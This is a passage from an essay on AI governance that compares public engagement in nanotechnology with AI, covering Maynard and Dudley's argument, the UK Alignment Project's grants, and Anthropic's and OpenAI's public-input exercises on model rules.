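In a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they also summarised for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University argued that AI developers were neglecting lessons from nanotechnology. People in nanotechnology had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared a similar backlash, so they brought in campaigners, social scientists and others from outside the field. The resulting partnerships and standards helped the technology to thrive. In AI, by contrast, the White House was mostly consulting chief executives, and the Senate was favouring technical experts in its hearings. Maynard and Dudley wanted developers to involve outsiders early and often, because people can understand how a technology might affect them without knowing how it works.

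Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) had similarly argued, in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, that recent discussions of AI had made little use of the lessons from earlier technologies. They analysed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018.

The forum and Cambridge strongly support the argument that outsiders can contribute. The claim that engagement helped nanotechnology to thrive is much less certain, and Maynard was a leading participant in the efforts he praises. A rival explanation is that few people were paying attention, and people are unlikely to boycott something they have barely heard of. Cobb (2011), one of the forum's organisers, notes that public awareness of nanotechnology had stayed low and knowledge of it had barely increased. The first products were also fairly unremarkable, and nobody has linked them to a disaster.

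Engagement did not always calm people either. Protesters disrupted several of the public meetings on nanotechnology that France held in 2009 and 2010. Early debate can also focus on the wrong thing. The World Economic Forum (2017) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who thought his side had "probably lost ten years" worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts of it were dangerous.

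AI developers cannot count on public indifference, because huge numbers of people use AI and many worry about their jobs. This makes Maynard and Dudley's advice more relevant to AI, even if they overrate its effect on nanotechnology.

### Public research and public input on AI

In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which resembles the risk research Congress wanted for nanotechnology. It pays for research on keeping AI systems under control and making them do what people intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and said the fund had grown to £27 million. Those projects have had little time to produce results. The institute's partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so some of the support comes from companies whose products the researchers may criticise.

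£27 million is less than 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. American officials could divide the nanotechnology budget between development and risk research, but no government controls most of the money for frontier AI.

Companies have run some public deliberation themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. Participants proposed rules online and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The principles they agreed on overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to disabled people.

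Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's list and another on its own list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on accessibility to the constitution of the models it sold. This addition is a more definite result than anyone has found for the 2008 forum, probably because the organisation that ran the exercise could also change the product.

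In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its written rules where respondents disagreed with them. Both companies decided which suggestions to accept, and both chose to ask only how a model should answer its users. In a closer equivalent to the Cambridge review, residents would consider whether, and under what conditions, a company should train a more dangerous model, and a public body with the power to refuse would wait for their answer.
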